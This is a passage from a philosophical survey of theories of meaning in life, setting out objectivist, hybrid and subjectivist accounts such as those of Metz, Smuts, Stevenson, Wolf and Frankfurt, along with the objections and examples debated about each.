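### Students, technicians and asteroids

Completing Wolf's theory in this way would help only if Metz's account were clear enough. In *Conceptualizing great meaning in life*, Landau (2013) calls Metz's account probably the best theory of its type but finds it both too broad and too narrow.

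Metz's theory looks too broad because a student may have to work harder to understand relativity than Einstein did to discover it. She directs as much reason as he did at the same fundamental conditions, yet few people would say that studying physics gives her life great meaning. Metz had suggested also requiring that the person make some advance on the past. Landau replied that this would exclude people who prevent a decline, such as a scientist who diverts an asteroid from the Earth. Metz answered that preventing a decline can itself be an advance if things turn out much better than they would have without the person. This answer works, but it makes the meaning of a life depend on a comparison with events that never happened.

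The theory looks too narrow because many great achievements seem to provide only necessary conditions for what is fundamental in human life. Someone who cures cancer allows patients to go on loving and learning, but the cure does not explain whom they love or what they learn. Metz can't credit this person if he excludes necessary conditions, but Landau argues that including them all would require him to credit the technician whose small improvement made an important experiment possible, and the workers who kept the electricity on.

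Metz could reply by appealing to the clause about threats. Cancer threatens people's ability to choose how to live, whereas the technician merely supplied a part. But a chief of police who keeps order in a large city also protects people's choices from threats, and Landau thinks people do not normally consider such a life highly meaningful. Metz would have to say either that they are wrong or that the chief's work falls short in some other way. The objection therefore still applies, though with less force.

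Landau's question about how much a fundamental condition must explain remains unanswered. The Higgs boson, which physicists use to explain why things have mass, is in one sense responsible for every daffodil, but it does not explain why daffodils are yellow. Metz says that a fundamental condition must be "largely" responsible for "many" others, which sets no clear boundary. A theory of meaning may not need one, as Landau suggests, but the vagueness is still awkward for Metz because he makes the same complaint about Wolf.

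Landau also imagines a double of Einstein who did everything the real one did, except that a rival published the theory of relativity two days earlier. Most people would not consider the double's life highly meaningful, so success seems to matter. Metz accepts this. He thinks a well-planned attempt to help someone can be morally praiseworthy even if it fails, but that it adds much more meaning if the person benefits. Landau's example is therefore consistent with Metz's theory, and it shows that two people could have the same abilities, effort and devotion but very different amounts of meaning in their lives.

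### Love and laughter

Because Metz's theory is built on reason, it might seem to favour intellectuals. In *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, Kershnar argues that Metz has not shown that meaning in life exists, and that his theory probably fails to capture it even if it does. As Metz recounts the second objection, Kershnar compares two women. One is a peasant in a Jewish village who accepts whatever her rabbi tells her and whose life is full of love, laughter, family and tradition. The other is a superb violinist and influential philosopher who married late and has a strained relationship with her adopted daughter. Kershnar thinks the peasant's life has more meaning and that Metz cannot explain why.

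Metz is not confident that it does, but he agrees that his theory must give her a decent share. He argues that love is itself a use of reason, because it involves imagining what it is like to be another person, sharing their joys and sorrows, and acting for their sake. Deep love also involves valuing not just their looks but their character, which is fundamental to how their life goes. Laughter often depends on noticing that things do not fit together. Metz admits that he has no theory of which kinds of humour matter most.

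This answers the charge that the theory leaves out love. It also stretches "reason" to cover almost everything people can do and other animals supposedly cannot, so the word excludes less than it first seemed to. Whether the peasant's life has more meaning than the philosopher's is still unsettled, because each side relies on its own intuition.

Kershnar's other objection is that what Metz calls meaning may just be objective well-being. Metz replies with the example of a passenger who gives up her seat in a lifeboat so that someone else can live. She gains meaning but loses all her future well-being. The example shows that meaning is not the whole of objective well-being, but it could still be one part, such as virtue, that grows while the rest shrinks.

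Metz also complains that Kershnar cannot consistently deny that meaning exists and use intuitions about meaning to attack the theory. But Kershnar's second objection starts from "even if there is", and he can consistently grant an opponent's assumption for the sake of argument. In *Meaning in Life Does Not Exist and Would Not Focus on Rationality*, Kershnar maintains both objections and argues that Metz's replies fail.

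### A frog jumps into a pond

In *Review of Thaddeus Metz's Meaning in Life*, the Japanese philosopher Minao Kukita (2015) uses Basho's haiku as a counterexample to Metz's theory. The best-known haiku, by Basho, describes the sound of a frog jumping into an old pond. Another of his is about fleas, lice and a horse urinating near his pillow. Kukita argues that if these poems are about fundamental conditions of human existence, almost anything could be, and the idea of a fundamental condition is arbitrary. If they are not, then on Kukita's view great art does not need a fundamental subject, and the theory cannot explain why writing them added meaning to Basho's life.

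Metz prefers the first option. He thinks the horse poem conveys poverty, irritation and loneliness, and that the frog poem might prompt reflection on change, or on being absorbed by nature. These readings are sensible, but a sympathetic critic could find something equally deep in a good poem about dust, which was Metz's example of a trivial subject. His fallback is that a fundamental subject is characteristic of great art but not necessary for it. That weaker claim would no longer explain what makes every great work meaningful. Kukita's objection is the most damaging one to the theory's central idea.

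Kukita also says he shares few of the intuitions Metz relies on. He would not want anyone to judge his life meaningless by some objective measure, and he would not judge anyone else's life that way. He suggests Metz should test his intuitions scientifically instead of favouring those of his fellow analytic philosophers. In *Précis of Meaning in Life*, Metz (2015) acknowledges that the theory mainly captures intuitions in the English-speaking philosophical literature.

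Metz believes there are facts about meaning that do not depend on what anyone thinks, but he argues that his project would be worthwhile even if there were none. It would then resemble finding the grammar behind a society's judgments. That is reasonable, but it would change what the theory can show about self-reports. If a person felt that her life was meaningful but it failed Metz's test, her judgment would break the rules of one tradition without necessarily being mistaken.

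### An evening-class teacher

Suppose Metz is right, and a woman has taught adults to read at an evening college for twenty years. She failed at school herself. She works hard, finds the job more tiring than rewarding, and is happily married.

Her teaching supports her students' ability to make their own choices, which is fundamental to a human life. Metz revised his principle so that it clearly covers people like her, who help others to use their reason. He still thinks that people gain more meaning from exercising an excellence themselves than from enabling someone else to exercise it to the same degree. Her marriage counts because she loves her husband for his character, and a person's character is fundamental to that person's life. If her own failure led her to teach, the shape of her life also adds meaning. She misses some further meaning because she lacks enthusiasm for the job, but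 this does not cancel the meaning she has.

She can report how hard she works, why she thinks she does it and how she feels about it. An assessor using Metz's theory would also need to know things that she may be unable to report, however honest and thoughtful she is:

- whether the students she lost touch with kept reading, and whether they would have learned without her;
- how much reading changed the course of their lives, beyond making a few errands easier;
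- whether the student whose humiliating story she used in a fundraising appeal agreed freely, or felt unable to refuse;
- whether she treats some students worse because of a prejudice that she has never noticed;
- whether her husband really has the character that she loves;
- whether her failure at school led her to teach, or whether she came to believe this later because it made a good story;
- what other teachers will do with her methods after she dies.

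Even with all these facts, the assessor could not yet say whether the teacher's life is meaningful on balance. Metz counts a life as meaningful on balance only if it comes fairly close to the most meaning that any human being could achieve in the physical world. The teacher would have to know that maximum before she could say whether her own life is meaningful in his sense.

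## Theories on which a life can be meaningful without the person feeling it

Suppose Mother Teresa had run her homes for the sick and dying in Calcutta well for decades, but had been bored by the work and never felt that it was really hers. On Wolf's theory, the work would have given her life no meaning, because she wouldn't have loved it, found it fulfilling or felt anything similar about it. On Metz's theory, it would have given her life a good deal of meaning, because he thinks being attracted to what one does adds meaning but isn't necessary for it. Other philosophers go further and think the meaning of a life lies in the good it does, so her boredom would matter only if it made her worse at the job.

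The favourite example of philosophers who defend these theories is George Bailey, the hero of Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946). When his family's small-town bank is about to fail, George decides that his life has been worthless and prepares to kill himself. An angel then shows him Pottersville, the miserable place the town would have become without him, and he changes his mind. Smuts (2013), in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, argues that George had been mistaken about his life, which was already meaningful and would have been even if the angel had never come and he had died in despair. Smuts thinks every hybrid theory faces similar counterexamples, because one can describe a person who lacks whatever feeling or attitude the theory requires and still leads a meaningful life.

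George is an imperfect example for this argument, because he despairs for only one night, and he loves his family and cares about the town. Wolf allows for slumps, so she can say that his years of attachment had already met her condition. On the bridge, he lacks a true belief about his life, but Wolf's theory does not require one. The imagined Mother Teresa is a harder case for Wolf, because she knows exactly how much good she does and is still never drawn to it. Metz gives a simpler example of the same kind, a person who volunteers to be bored so that many others will not be.

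### Three ways of counting the good

Smuts holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that the person causes good, a view he calls the *good cause account*. The person need not intend the good or know about it, and it doesn't matter whether someone else would otherwise have caused it. The good can include benefits to other people, achievement, beauty and the moral worth of what the person does, and Smuts admits that he has no formula for weighing these against each other. He also says that the theory needs a narrow notion of cause, on which his parents' conceiving him did not cause him to stub his toe, but he does not work out where to draw the line.

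Part of his case rests on how people talk. Someone who says "My life is insignificant" is worried that her life lacks a certain value, not complaining of a lack of fulfillment. She is dissatisfied because she believes her life lacks that value. That seems right about "insignificant", but people also call their lives meaningless when they feel empty or detached, and a hybrid theorist could cite that usage just as fairly.

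Bramble (2015), in *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life*, gives separate conditions for a time and for a whole life:

- A person's life is meaningful at a particular time just in case their surviving at that time would be good in some way.
- A person's life as a whole was meaningful just in case the world was, or will be, better in some way because they existed.

A life can be meaningful as a whole without being meaningful at a particular time. A surgeon who saved hundreds of patients and now lies in an irreversible coma has had a meaningful life, but her surviving another month may do no good to anyone. Whether a life is meaningful at a particular time also depends on what would actually happen, not on what the person is able to do. Bramble gives the example of someone with millions to spare. If he would never give any of it to Oxfam, his ability to do so adds nothing to the meaning of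 his life now.

On Bramble's theory, the person living the life counts as well as other people. *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, Stevenson's doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, discusses Bramble's example of a botanist shipwrecked alone on an island full of exotic plants. The botanist is now useless to everyone else but is overjoyed to be free to study the plants. Bramble is tempted to say that the botanist's life has become more meaningful, because surviving is good in a way that depends on the botanist's own interests. Enthusiasm can therefore add meaning on his theory, although a lack of it does not take meaning away.

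Stevenson rejects that verdict. On his own theory, the meaning of a life is a balance:

benefit to the well-being of others − harm to the well-being of others

The theory is a form of welfarism because only well-being counts, and it is asymmetric because the person's own well-being does not. He supports the asymmetry with an example from Metz. A mother has a little food, which would do her slightly more good than it would do her young son. If her own well-being counted equally, she would gain more meaning by eating the food than by giving it to him, which seems backwards. The example shows only that her well-being should count for less than his. The better reason for excluding it entirely is that eating chocolate, for example, can be good for someone without seeming to add any meaning to her life.

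Stevenson holds that only the well-being of others counts, so he has to explain why art and science seem meaningful in themselves. He imagines Bozart, an unknown contemporary of Mozart who by coincidence composed the same music. Nobody heard it, and the scores burned. Stevenson judges that Bozart's life was meaningless, though perhaps fulfilling, and concludes that Mozart's life gained meaning from his music only because it benefited listeners. Smuts could credit Bozart with an achievement. The comparison suggests that reaching an audience adds meaning, but one can accept that and still think that writing *The Marriage of Figaro* in obscurity would add some.

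The balance also raises a problem about addition. Suppose one person brings about a world of ten billion people whose lives are each worth 100 units of well-being, a trillion units in total. Another brings about a world of a trillion and one people whose lives are each worth one unit, which makes them barely worth living. The second total is larger by one, so the second person apparently had the more meaningful life. Stevenson replies that people have no firm idea what a barely worthwhile life is like. They may be picturing lives that are not worth living at all, or underrating lives that are. That may weaken the reaction to the example, but he still has to accept that many tiny benefits can outweigh a few large ones. He accepts, for instance, that Grumpy Cat, whose sour expression amused millions of people online, may have had a very meaningful life. If the amusement adds up to enough, the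 cat's life was more meaningful than a good nurse's.

### Lives that score below zero

If doing good adds meaning to a life, doing harm should presumably subtract it. Stephen Campbell and Sven Nyholm, in *Anti-Meaning and Why It Matters*, treat anti-meaning as the opposite of meaning and not just its absence, much as debt differs from having no money. A man who spends his life counting blades of grass scores zero because he has done nothing for anyone, while a murderer who has helped almost nobody scores below zero.

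Smuts accepts this and gives Hitler's life as an example of one with a great deal of negative meaning. Stevenson's arithmetic gives the same result, but this is hard to see because he calls a life meaningless both when it does nothing for others and when it harms them.

A single net score can also hide large differences between lives. Suppose a doctor saves fifty patients and secretly murdered fifty others who would have lived just as long and as well. If his deeds had no other effects, he would get the same score on Stevenson's theory as the man who counted grass. Smuts can place the doctor lower, because he also counts the moral worth of what people do. Another solution is to report meaning and anti-meaning separately.

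Bramble's condition for a whole life is harder to combine with anti-meaning, because it requires only that the world be better *in some way*. A tyrant who once fed a hungry child seems to meet it. A defender could answer that a life meets the condition if it has any meaning at all, and that the tyrant's life also contains an enormous amount of anti-meaning. But then calling a life meaningful is only weak praise. Bramble may not object, since according to Stevenson he concludes that almost every human life is meaningful.

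### Good done by accident

Wolf uses the example of a Sisyphus who unknowingly scares off vultures to argue that useful effects are not enough to make a life meaningful. Smuts accepts what Wolf finds absurd, that Sisyphus's life is somewhat meaningful if his stone-rolling protects a village. The life contains no achievement, because Sisyphus did not aim at the result. It may also not be worth living, since Smuts thinks meaning is only one of the things that make a life worth living. He suspects that Sisyphus would rather not have been born.

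Bramble asks what one could say to Sisyphus if he were about to throw himself off a cliff because his life seemed pointless. Telling him about the vultures would be a fitting reply, which suggests that it answers his worry. But once he knows about them, he can also start rolling the stone for the villagers' sake, so a hybrid theorist can agree that he should be told without agreeing that his earlier years were meaningful.

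A villain who poisons a reservoir and accidentally cures an epidemic is a more awkward case. Smuts says that the villain's wickedness counts against him and will often outweigh the good, but that someone who accidentally saves millions of lives has had a meaningful life whatever he intended. He compares the villain with the reverse case, a kindly woman who devotes her life to treating the sick with leeches and does them terrible harm. He judges her life meaningless despite her good intentions, and sees no reason to treat the villain differently. But many people would probably say that her life had at least some meaning because of what she was trying to do, and they will not find the comparison persuasive.

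Stevenson thinks that a person's intentions do not in themselves make a life more or less meaningful. He imagines a secret diary in which Nelson Mandela confesses that he acted out of narcissism and a wish for racial supremacy. Readers would think much less of Mandela, but Stevenson doubts that they would call his life meaningless. He also points to Alexander Fleming, who found penicillin because of an accident with a petri dish, though Fleming still had to recognize that the mould was killing bacteria. Forrest Gump, who blunders into one success after another in the film named after him, is a clearer example of pure luck. The philosophers Berit Brogaard and Barry Smith use him to argue that a life is not meaningful unless the person is properly responsible for its results, but Stevenson thinks that audiences see Gump's life as meaningful.

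If meaning requires neither intention nor awareness, there is no obvious reason to restrict it to people. Smuts grants that a dog like Lassie would lead a meaningful life. Stevenson adds the example of a real dog, Smoky, who pulled a telegraph wire through a 70-foot pipe at an Allied airfield in the Second World War and saved hundreds of men from three days of digging under threat of bombing. He also argues that an object such as a musician's instrument or a pacemaker can have a meaningful existence because it makes someone's life go better.

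Many readers will accept the example of the dog but resist that of the pacemaker. Stevenson's evidence is that people readily call such objects meaningful, but they usually mean meaningful *to* someone. When a critic says that Bozart's music made his life meaningful to him, Stevenson replies that being meaningful to someone is no guide to being meaningful. He can say that the cases differ because the instrument benefits someone else, but then he is relying on his theory rather than on how people speak. A theory that applies equally to a person and a pacemaker may be a theory of usefulness, which is only part of what people want from a meaningful life.

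### Good that would have happened anyway

In *It's a Wonderful Life*, the angel persuades George by showing him a world in which he was never born. Smuts asks what would follow if that world had been better. In his version, George's mother has a different son, who gets rich and invests in the town. George's wife marries a more cheerful man, and his friend the taxi driver gets a cheaper loan and sends his child to college. Everyone would have been better off without George, so it might seem that his life had no meaning.

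Smuts denies this. The good George did is still his doing, just as a gunman has still killed his victim even if a second gunman was standing by in case he missed. Smuts gives an extreme example. Suppose that without Hitler another Nazi would have carried out the same genocide, and that the only difference Hitler made was to give one homeless child a hot meal. A theory that counted only the difference he made would imply that his life had positive meaning.

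This is a strong argument against measuring a life only by comparison with a world that lacks it. It is awkward for Bramble, whose condition for a whole life is that the world is better in some way because the person existed. He considers someone who rescues a drowning child when a friend would otherwise have done so. In one sense, he says, the rescuer has done nothing good, since the world would have been no worse without the rescue. The words "in some way" make this less of a problem, because the rescuer's existence has probably improved something else, for example by sparing the friend from getting wet.

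Stevenson agrees with Smuts that the rescue adds meaning to the rescuer's life. He says nobody would leave the rescue to the friend just because the friend would save the child anyway, but many people would if the friend swam better and was already in the water. What would otherwise happen matters to someone deciding what to do, including someone choosing a career to help people, but it matters less when others look back and ask what she did with her life. The theories concern that later question, and Smuts's answer to it is more convincing.

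### Harm that comes after death

In a footnote, Bramble asks whether Einstein's life would still be a model of meaning if his ideas, by making nuclear weapons possible, ended up doing more harm than good. He leaves the question open.

On Stevenson's theory, how meaningful a life is depends on the total benefit and harm it causes. Harm counts whenever it occurs, so a nuclear war next century could turn Einstein's balance negative. Benefits count even if they don't last. Stevenson imagines someone who donates a kidney to a child named Robyn, who either dies in a car accident as a teenager, lives to old age, or becomes immortal and prevents the heat death of the universe. The donation adds meaning to the donor's life in every case, but most in the third. This is a good reply to Tolstoy's worry that nothing matters because everything perishes. It also means that the same donation can add more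 or less meaning to the donor's life depending on what someone else does much later.

Under the narrow notion of cause that Smuts wants, the bombs' effects might not count as Einstein's, because thousands of other people decided to build them. But thousands of other people also built the navigation satellites whose clocks engineers correct using relativity, so the same rule should deny him credit for such distant benefits. His life would then owe its meaning mostly to the discovery itself and what it taught other physicists. Smuts can accept this because he counts achievement, but it is a bigger problem for Stevenson, who counts only benefits.

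### A commitment instead of a feeling

Much of the appeal of all three theories comes from cases like those of George and Mother Teresa. *Meaning in Life: In Defense of the Hybrid View* (Evers and van Smeden, 2016) argues that such counterexamples to the hybrid view do not clearly succeed. *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Meaning in Life* (Landau, 2017) quotes Evers and van Smeden's replies and tries to rebut them.

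Evers and van Smeden suggest that the angel may have shown George only that his life was *valuable* in ways he had not noticed. That would be reason enough to go on living, whether or not his life had been meaningful before he felt anything about it. Landau answers that it does not matter what the film is meant to show, because one can rename the hero George Gailey and specify that he feels fulfilled because he sees that his life was meaningful all along. But this assumes the disputed conclusion. A hybrid theorist will say that Gailey sees how much good he has done, and that the two sides disagree about whether this amounted to meaning.

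Landau's argument is stronger in the case of Metz's bored volunteer. Evers and van Smeden reply that the volunteer may be fulfilled, because knowing that one contributes to something important can be fulfilling. Landau then stipulates that this volunteer never feels fulfilled. They suggest that the stipulation may be incoherent, but Landau is right that they need an argument for this. People often do useful things out of duty and get no satisfaction from them.

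Evers and van Smeden propose a stronger version of the theory than Wolf's, replacing the feeling of fulfillment with the active pursuit of projects that a person values. In their sense, a person values a project when she is wholeheartedly committed to it and happy to structure her life around it. A Mother Teresa who was bored every day but wholeheartedly devoted to the sick would meet this condition, but not if she felt alienated from the work and carried on only because she could not justify stopping.

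They test the proposal on Bramble's example of Alice, who manages the economy because nobody else has the talent for it. She finds the job "utter drudgery" but knows how much good she is doing. If Alice is wholeheartedly committed to the job, they say, her life may well be meaningful, as their theory implies. If she merely recognizes that the economy is important, they find her condition more troubling. Landau raises a third possibility, in which Alice weighs her own happiness against the millions of people she can save from a crisis, decides that their claim is slightly stronger, and does the job dutifully and bitterly for the rest of her career. She is committed, but she is not happy to build her life around the work. Landau expects many readers to find her life meaningful, and if those readers are right, the revised theory is false too.

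Readers will probably disagree about whether this Alice's life is meaningful, and describing her in more detail will not help much. Someone who sympathizes with hybrid theories feels that a life cannot be meaningful if the person is alienated from it. Stevenson says this reaction is really about fulfillment, a separate good that Alice's life lacks. A hybrid theorist can likewise say that Alice's life is useful and admirable, but that those are separate goods too. Because each side can reclassify the other's evidence, choosing between the theories requires something besides more examples. Landau himself says that his reply does not settle the debate.

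The exchange narrows the disagreement to resentful service. Hybrid theorists can now grant that a dull and tiring life of service is meaningful if the person is devoted to it. Nobody in the exchange thinks fulfillment is sufficient for meaning, and on the revised hybrid theory it is not necessary either.

### Felt meaning as indirect evidence

If someone accurately reports years of emptiness, then on Wolf's theory their life lacked something that meaning requires. That doesn't follow if Smuts or Stevenson is right, because the report might come from someone who has done nothing for anyone or from the imagined Mother Teresa. Even on Evers and van Smeden's theory, it might come from someone bored but devoted, whose life could still be meaningful.

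Felt meaning could still be indirect evidence of objective meaning. People who find their work meaningful may put more into it and keep at it longer, and some find it meaningful because they can see that they are helping. The strength of this evidence depends on how visible the effects are. A nurse watches her patients recover, but an engineer who makes a city's water safer never meets the people who would have fallen ill. Harm can be invisible too. A woman who unknowingly harms her patients by treating them with leeches may have their gratitude and a strong sense of purpose. On these theories, her life could have negative meaning even if she gave it the highest rating on a questionnaire.

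Asking people to judge the good they do might come closer to measuring meaning than asking how they feel. But their answers would be only as good as their information, and they would have no more authority than anyone else who knew the same facts. A researcher would learn more about how meaningful George's life was by interviewing the people of his town than by interviewing George. The researcher would also need to look for anyone George had harmed, and could not reach a final total because the children of the families he helped had not yet grown up.

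## Theories on which meaning depends on the person, and what a report could still miss

Smuts and Stevenson would judge George Bailey's life by what he did for his town, whereas a subjectivist would judge it by his own attitudes. If the subjectivist is right, George can report the meaning of his life much more reliably, though on most subjectivist theories he could still be wrong about it.

Subjectivists differ in how much they claim. *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in life* defines pure subjectivism as the view that caring about something in a suitable way is enough for it to add meaning to one's life. In *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, Parmer makes the weaker claim that some things without objective value can make a life meaningful, and leaves open whether objective value can also do so.

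### Doubts about objective value

People accept subjectivism mainly because the alternatives look worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes subjectivists as confident that some people's lives have meaning but unable to see how anything independent of the mind could provide it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) gives an argument for this doubt in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*. A thing is not important if everything would be exactly the same without it. But some differences are trivial, so an important thing must make an important difference. We therefore can't know whether the thing is important until we know whether the difference is, and the same question arises about that difference, and so on without end. Frankfurt concludes that this chain can end only with something a person actually cares about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of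 them, because the Greeks cared about their health.

Frankfurt's argument shows that importance has to start somewhere, but not that it starts with caring. Robert Nozick once used a similar regress to argue that meaning must come from God, but later allowed that the chain could end in something valuable for its own sake. An objectivist can give Frankfurt the same reply. A child's relief from agony is important, and nobody needs to find a further difference it makes.

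Frankfurt denies that anyone has rational criteria for picking out such things, which is a serious problem for pastimes, at least. Calhoun (2022), in *Theorizing About Meaning in Life*, points out that moral philosophers can test their theories against many shared judgments about right and wrong, but there are no comparable shared judgments about whether jigsaw puzzles, foreign travel or reading the classics are meaningful. Philosophers fall back on extreme examples such as Einstein and Mother Teresa, which favour theories that equate meaning with importance or contribution. Hauskeller (2016), in *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life*, adds that being an outsider does not in itself make someone's view of a life impartial, so even if everyone else thought a life pointless, that would only be their view.

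Frankfurt extends his doubts to morality, whose demands he thinks are important to people only because of what they care about. Many readers will be more confident that cruelty matters than they are of any step in his regress argument. But a subjectivist about meaning can believe that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone feels and still think that the meaning of a life depends on the person living it.

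Some philosophers also doubt that the usual counterexamples require objective value. In *Meaning in Life and the Metaphysics of Value*, Evers (2017) argues that one can reject lives of trivial or immoral satisfaction as meaningless without appealing to objective value. The year before, though, he had defended the hybrid view with van Smeden.

### Authenticity, absorption and a reason to get up

Other arguments for subjectivism start from familiar features of meaningful lives. A meaningful life seems to be an authentic one, in which people are true to what they care about. Meaning often comes from losing oneself in work or in another person. Meaning is also supposed to give a particular person a reason to get out of bed in the morning, which valuable activities cannot do for someone indifferent to all of them.

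Critics reply with the example of a man who maintains exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. He might be true to himself, completely absorbed, and eager to start again every morning, but the critics deny that this gives his life meaning. Hybrid theorists such as Wolf can also accept everything the arguments say about attitudes, since they too think that a meaningful life requires the person to care. The arguments support that requirement much better than they support the claim that caring is enough, for which subjectivists still depend on their doubts about objective value.

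The argument about getting up in the morning comes closest to supporting it. The philosopher David Wiggins objected that the will "craves objective reasons" and often could not go on without thinking it had them. That may be true of most people, but it shows only that they need to *believe* what they do is worthwhile. A subjectivist can build this belief into the theory, as Calhoun does.

### Four subjectivist theories

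For Frankfurt, the relevant attitude is love. He distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind losing the desire, but someone who cares about a goal wants to keep wanting it and feels it as a lapse if the desire fades. People cannot start or stop loving at will, and their love need not be a response to any value in what they love. For example, children seem valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love does not usually come from noticing that the children are exceptional.

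Frankfurt says that devotion to what one loves is enough to make a life meaningful, whatever the object is like (quoted in Martela, 2022, *Axiological Values Grounded in Basic Motivational Dispositions*). He also thinks that a desire becomes a person's own when they accept it, however they came to have it. So it would not matter that the gods injected Sisyphus with his love of stones. His life has meaning if he accepts that love, but not if he experiences it as a compulsion he wants to be rid of. The same applies to someone who collects string.

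According to Martela, Frankfurt admitted that even Hitler's love of Nazism gave his life value and meaning from Hitler's own point of view. Wolf replied that, on this view, someone who loved torturing people more than taking care of them would have to choose torture to have a more meaningful life. Frankfurt could say that people have other reasons not to torture, but on his account those reasons also depend on what the torturer cares about.

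On Calhoun's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, meaning depends on the person's judgment that they have good reason to value something highly for its own sake. Taylor's injection might not give Sisyphus this judgment, since he could love rolling stones and still think it silly. If he did judge that he had good reason to value it, his life would have meaning, and the same goes for the string collector. Calhoun can accept this result because she does not think people have settled intuitions about pastimes that it would contradict. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen objected that her account comes close to describing only satisfaction with life, or success in living by one's values. Calhoun notes that philosophers in this field often accuse one another of changing the subject, and she traces this partly to disagreement over whether a life should be meaningful to the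 person living it or to others.

Parmer's theory concerns a process. People are fulfilled by something, in Parmer's sense, when they care about it and do what their caring disposes them to do, whether or not they feel fulfilled. They are *becoming more fulfilled* when they aim to do an activity well and two further conditions hold:

- doing it well is at least part of what makes the thing they care about go better;
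- doing it well requires them to care about that thing more deeply or richly than they have so far, or to do more for it.

In Parmer's example, Sophie fell in love with philosophy as a student but lost interest once she understood what the work involved. She decides to persist because it had mattered to her so much for so long. Parmer thinks persisting makes her life more meaningful for her than giving up would, even if a truck kills her before her interest returns.

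Sisyphus also qualifies. Parmer argues that his work is not futile, because his goal is to roll the stone up the hill over and over, and he succeeds. He can even improve, for example by finding an easier path and coming to care about taking it. But he can learn only so much about rolling a stone. Parmer suggests that the meaning an activity can provide depends on how long a person can go on growing through it, which is why a concert pianist's life can be more meaningful than one devoted to flip cup, a drinking game. Eating excrement, another stock example, provides no meaning because nobody can do it well. Collecting string would presumably provide about as much meaning as flip cup.

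This theory handles trivial pursuits better than vicious ones. Parmer's conditions don't clearly exclude a torturer who refines his craft for decades. The theory also implies that a master pianist who plays superbly but never changes adds no further meaning to her life. Parmer accepts this, and thinks such a pianist might reasonably envy a less accomplished colleague who has more to discover.

Of these theories, Hauskeller's makes meaning depend most on the person. According to the publisher's description of his book *Meaning in Life: A Subjectivist Account* (2025), he holds that meaning exists only in the way people experience living their lives. On this view, people can't be mistaken in feeling that their lives are meaningful, although they can be mistaken in thinking that a statement is true. Hauskeller concludes that many people live meaningful lives and that meaning is not a measure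 of accomplishment.

The book discusses Taylor's Sisyphus, a collector of fridge magnets and a "meaning machine". Hauskeller's view seems to imply that Sisyphus and the collector have meaningful lives if they experience them as meaningful, and that anyone given this experience by a machine would too. Onoda's years in the jungle would also have been meaningful if he felt they were, whatever he did to the islanders.

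Other subjectivists accept results of this kind. Frans Svensson holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that it satisfies *categorical desires*, the desires that partly make someone who they are. He grants that a life spent only collecting rubber bands would be meaningful for someone with a categorical desire to collect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Raymond Belliotti as another philosopher who accepts such cases.

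Parmer partly explains why they sound so absurd. People who judge the collector's life may be imagining living it with their own interests, and it would probably mean very little to them. But even if they asked how meaningful the life is for the collector, many would still rank it below the pianist's.

### A motive most people share

Martela wants a subjectivist theory on which collecting rubber bands does not make a life meaningful. He takes a meaningful life to be, roughly, one that makes a positive contribution beyond itself, and asks why people find contributing valuable in its own right. He answers that humans evolved a desire to benefit others, which they did not choose and can hardly get rid of, so a value that matches this desire seems to need no further justification. Such a value depends on human minds but not on anyone's conscious preferences.

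As evidence for the desire, Martela cites an analysis of 616 experiments on giving. Most people gave away at least some of their money, even when they were anonymous and could expect nothing in return. In other experiments, including one in a small rural society in Vanuatu, people felt better after helping someone.

Rolling stones and collecting string do not satisfy this desire, so on Martela's theory they add no meaning, however much someone loves them. He reaches the same conclusion as Wolf about these cases without claiming, as she does, that some objects have worth in themselves. He also accepts the odd implication that helping other people would have no special meaning for a psychopath who has no concern for them.

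The experiments are good evidence that the desire exists, but they do not show that meaning should rest on it. Martela acknowledges this gap and presents basing meaning on the desire as a choice about which values to adopt. But by his own account, people may also have basic needs for autonomy and company. He chooses benevolence because he already thinks that meaning is about contribution, an idea he supports with examples such as Gandhi, nurses and firefighters. Calhoun would say that these examples favour his conclusion from the start.

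His theory also gives two answers about the Sisyphus who unknowingly scares vultures away from a village. Sisyphus's life is meaningless to him until someone tells him about the vultures, but he could then conclude that it had been meaningful all along, and an informed observer could have said so earlier. By the same reasoning, the life of the woman who treats the sick with leeches is meaningful to her, but an informed observer could say she is mistaken.

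### A standard that nobody has found

Christine Vitrano thinks each side is partly right. In her view, the concept of a meaningful life needs objective values, but no one has yet given a successful account of them. Until someone does, she would replace the concept with more useful terms.

According to Oxford University Press's summary of her chapter, Vitrano doubts that people share intuitions about worth, since some find marathon training fulfilling and others find it wearisome and pointless. But she also asks why philosophers should call a satisfying life meaningful instead of just happy if they drop the requirement of worth. She ends by describing a meaningful life as one in which a person lives morally and achieves happiness, which individuals define for themselves.

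Vitrano's moral condition keeps other people's taste from counting against the string collector, and it lets the killings on Lubang count directly against Onoda. But it is still subject to the dispute about objective value, because Frankfurt's doubts apply to it as much as to Wolf's condition of worth.

### Being wrong about one's own life

Smuts objects that if subjectivism were true, nobody could be mistaken about how meaningful their own life was, as George Bailey clearly was. Hauskeller accepts part of this implication, since he denies that anyone can wrongly feel that their life is meaningful. The objection fails against most other subjectivist theories because, as Parmer replies, meaning can depend on facts about a person that the person gets wrong. George, for example, was wrong about how much he had benefited his community. The philosopher Drew Chastain, who gives most importance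 to a subjective experience of connection, likewise denies that believing something is meaningful is enough to make it so.

People can be wrong about whether they are reaching their goals, as Onoda was if he sincerely believed in his mission. Suppose a widow spends ten years raising money for a hospice in her husband's name, then moves abroad, and a trustee steals the money. If she never learns of the theft, she will wrongly believe she achieved her goal, and she could make the same mistake about a goal of little worth.

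People can also misjudge what they care about. Frankfurt treats what a person cares about as a question of fact, and says that people often pretend to be acting out of love when they have other motives. A father may sincerely say that he lives for his daughter, whose tennis matches take up all his weekends. When she gives up the game, he loses interest in her and realizes that he loved winning, not her. A high score before then would have rested on a devotion he never had. A person's interest in their work may also fade too slowly for them to notice.

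Calhoun's theory leaves less room for such errors, because people can usually say what they think they have good reason to value. But someone who answers quickly may only repeat what their family or church expects, and might say something different after thinking about it.

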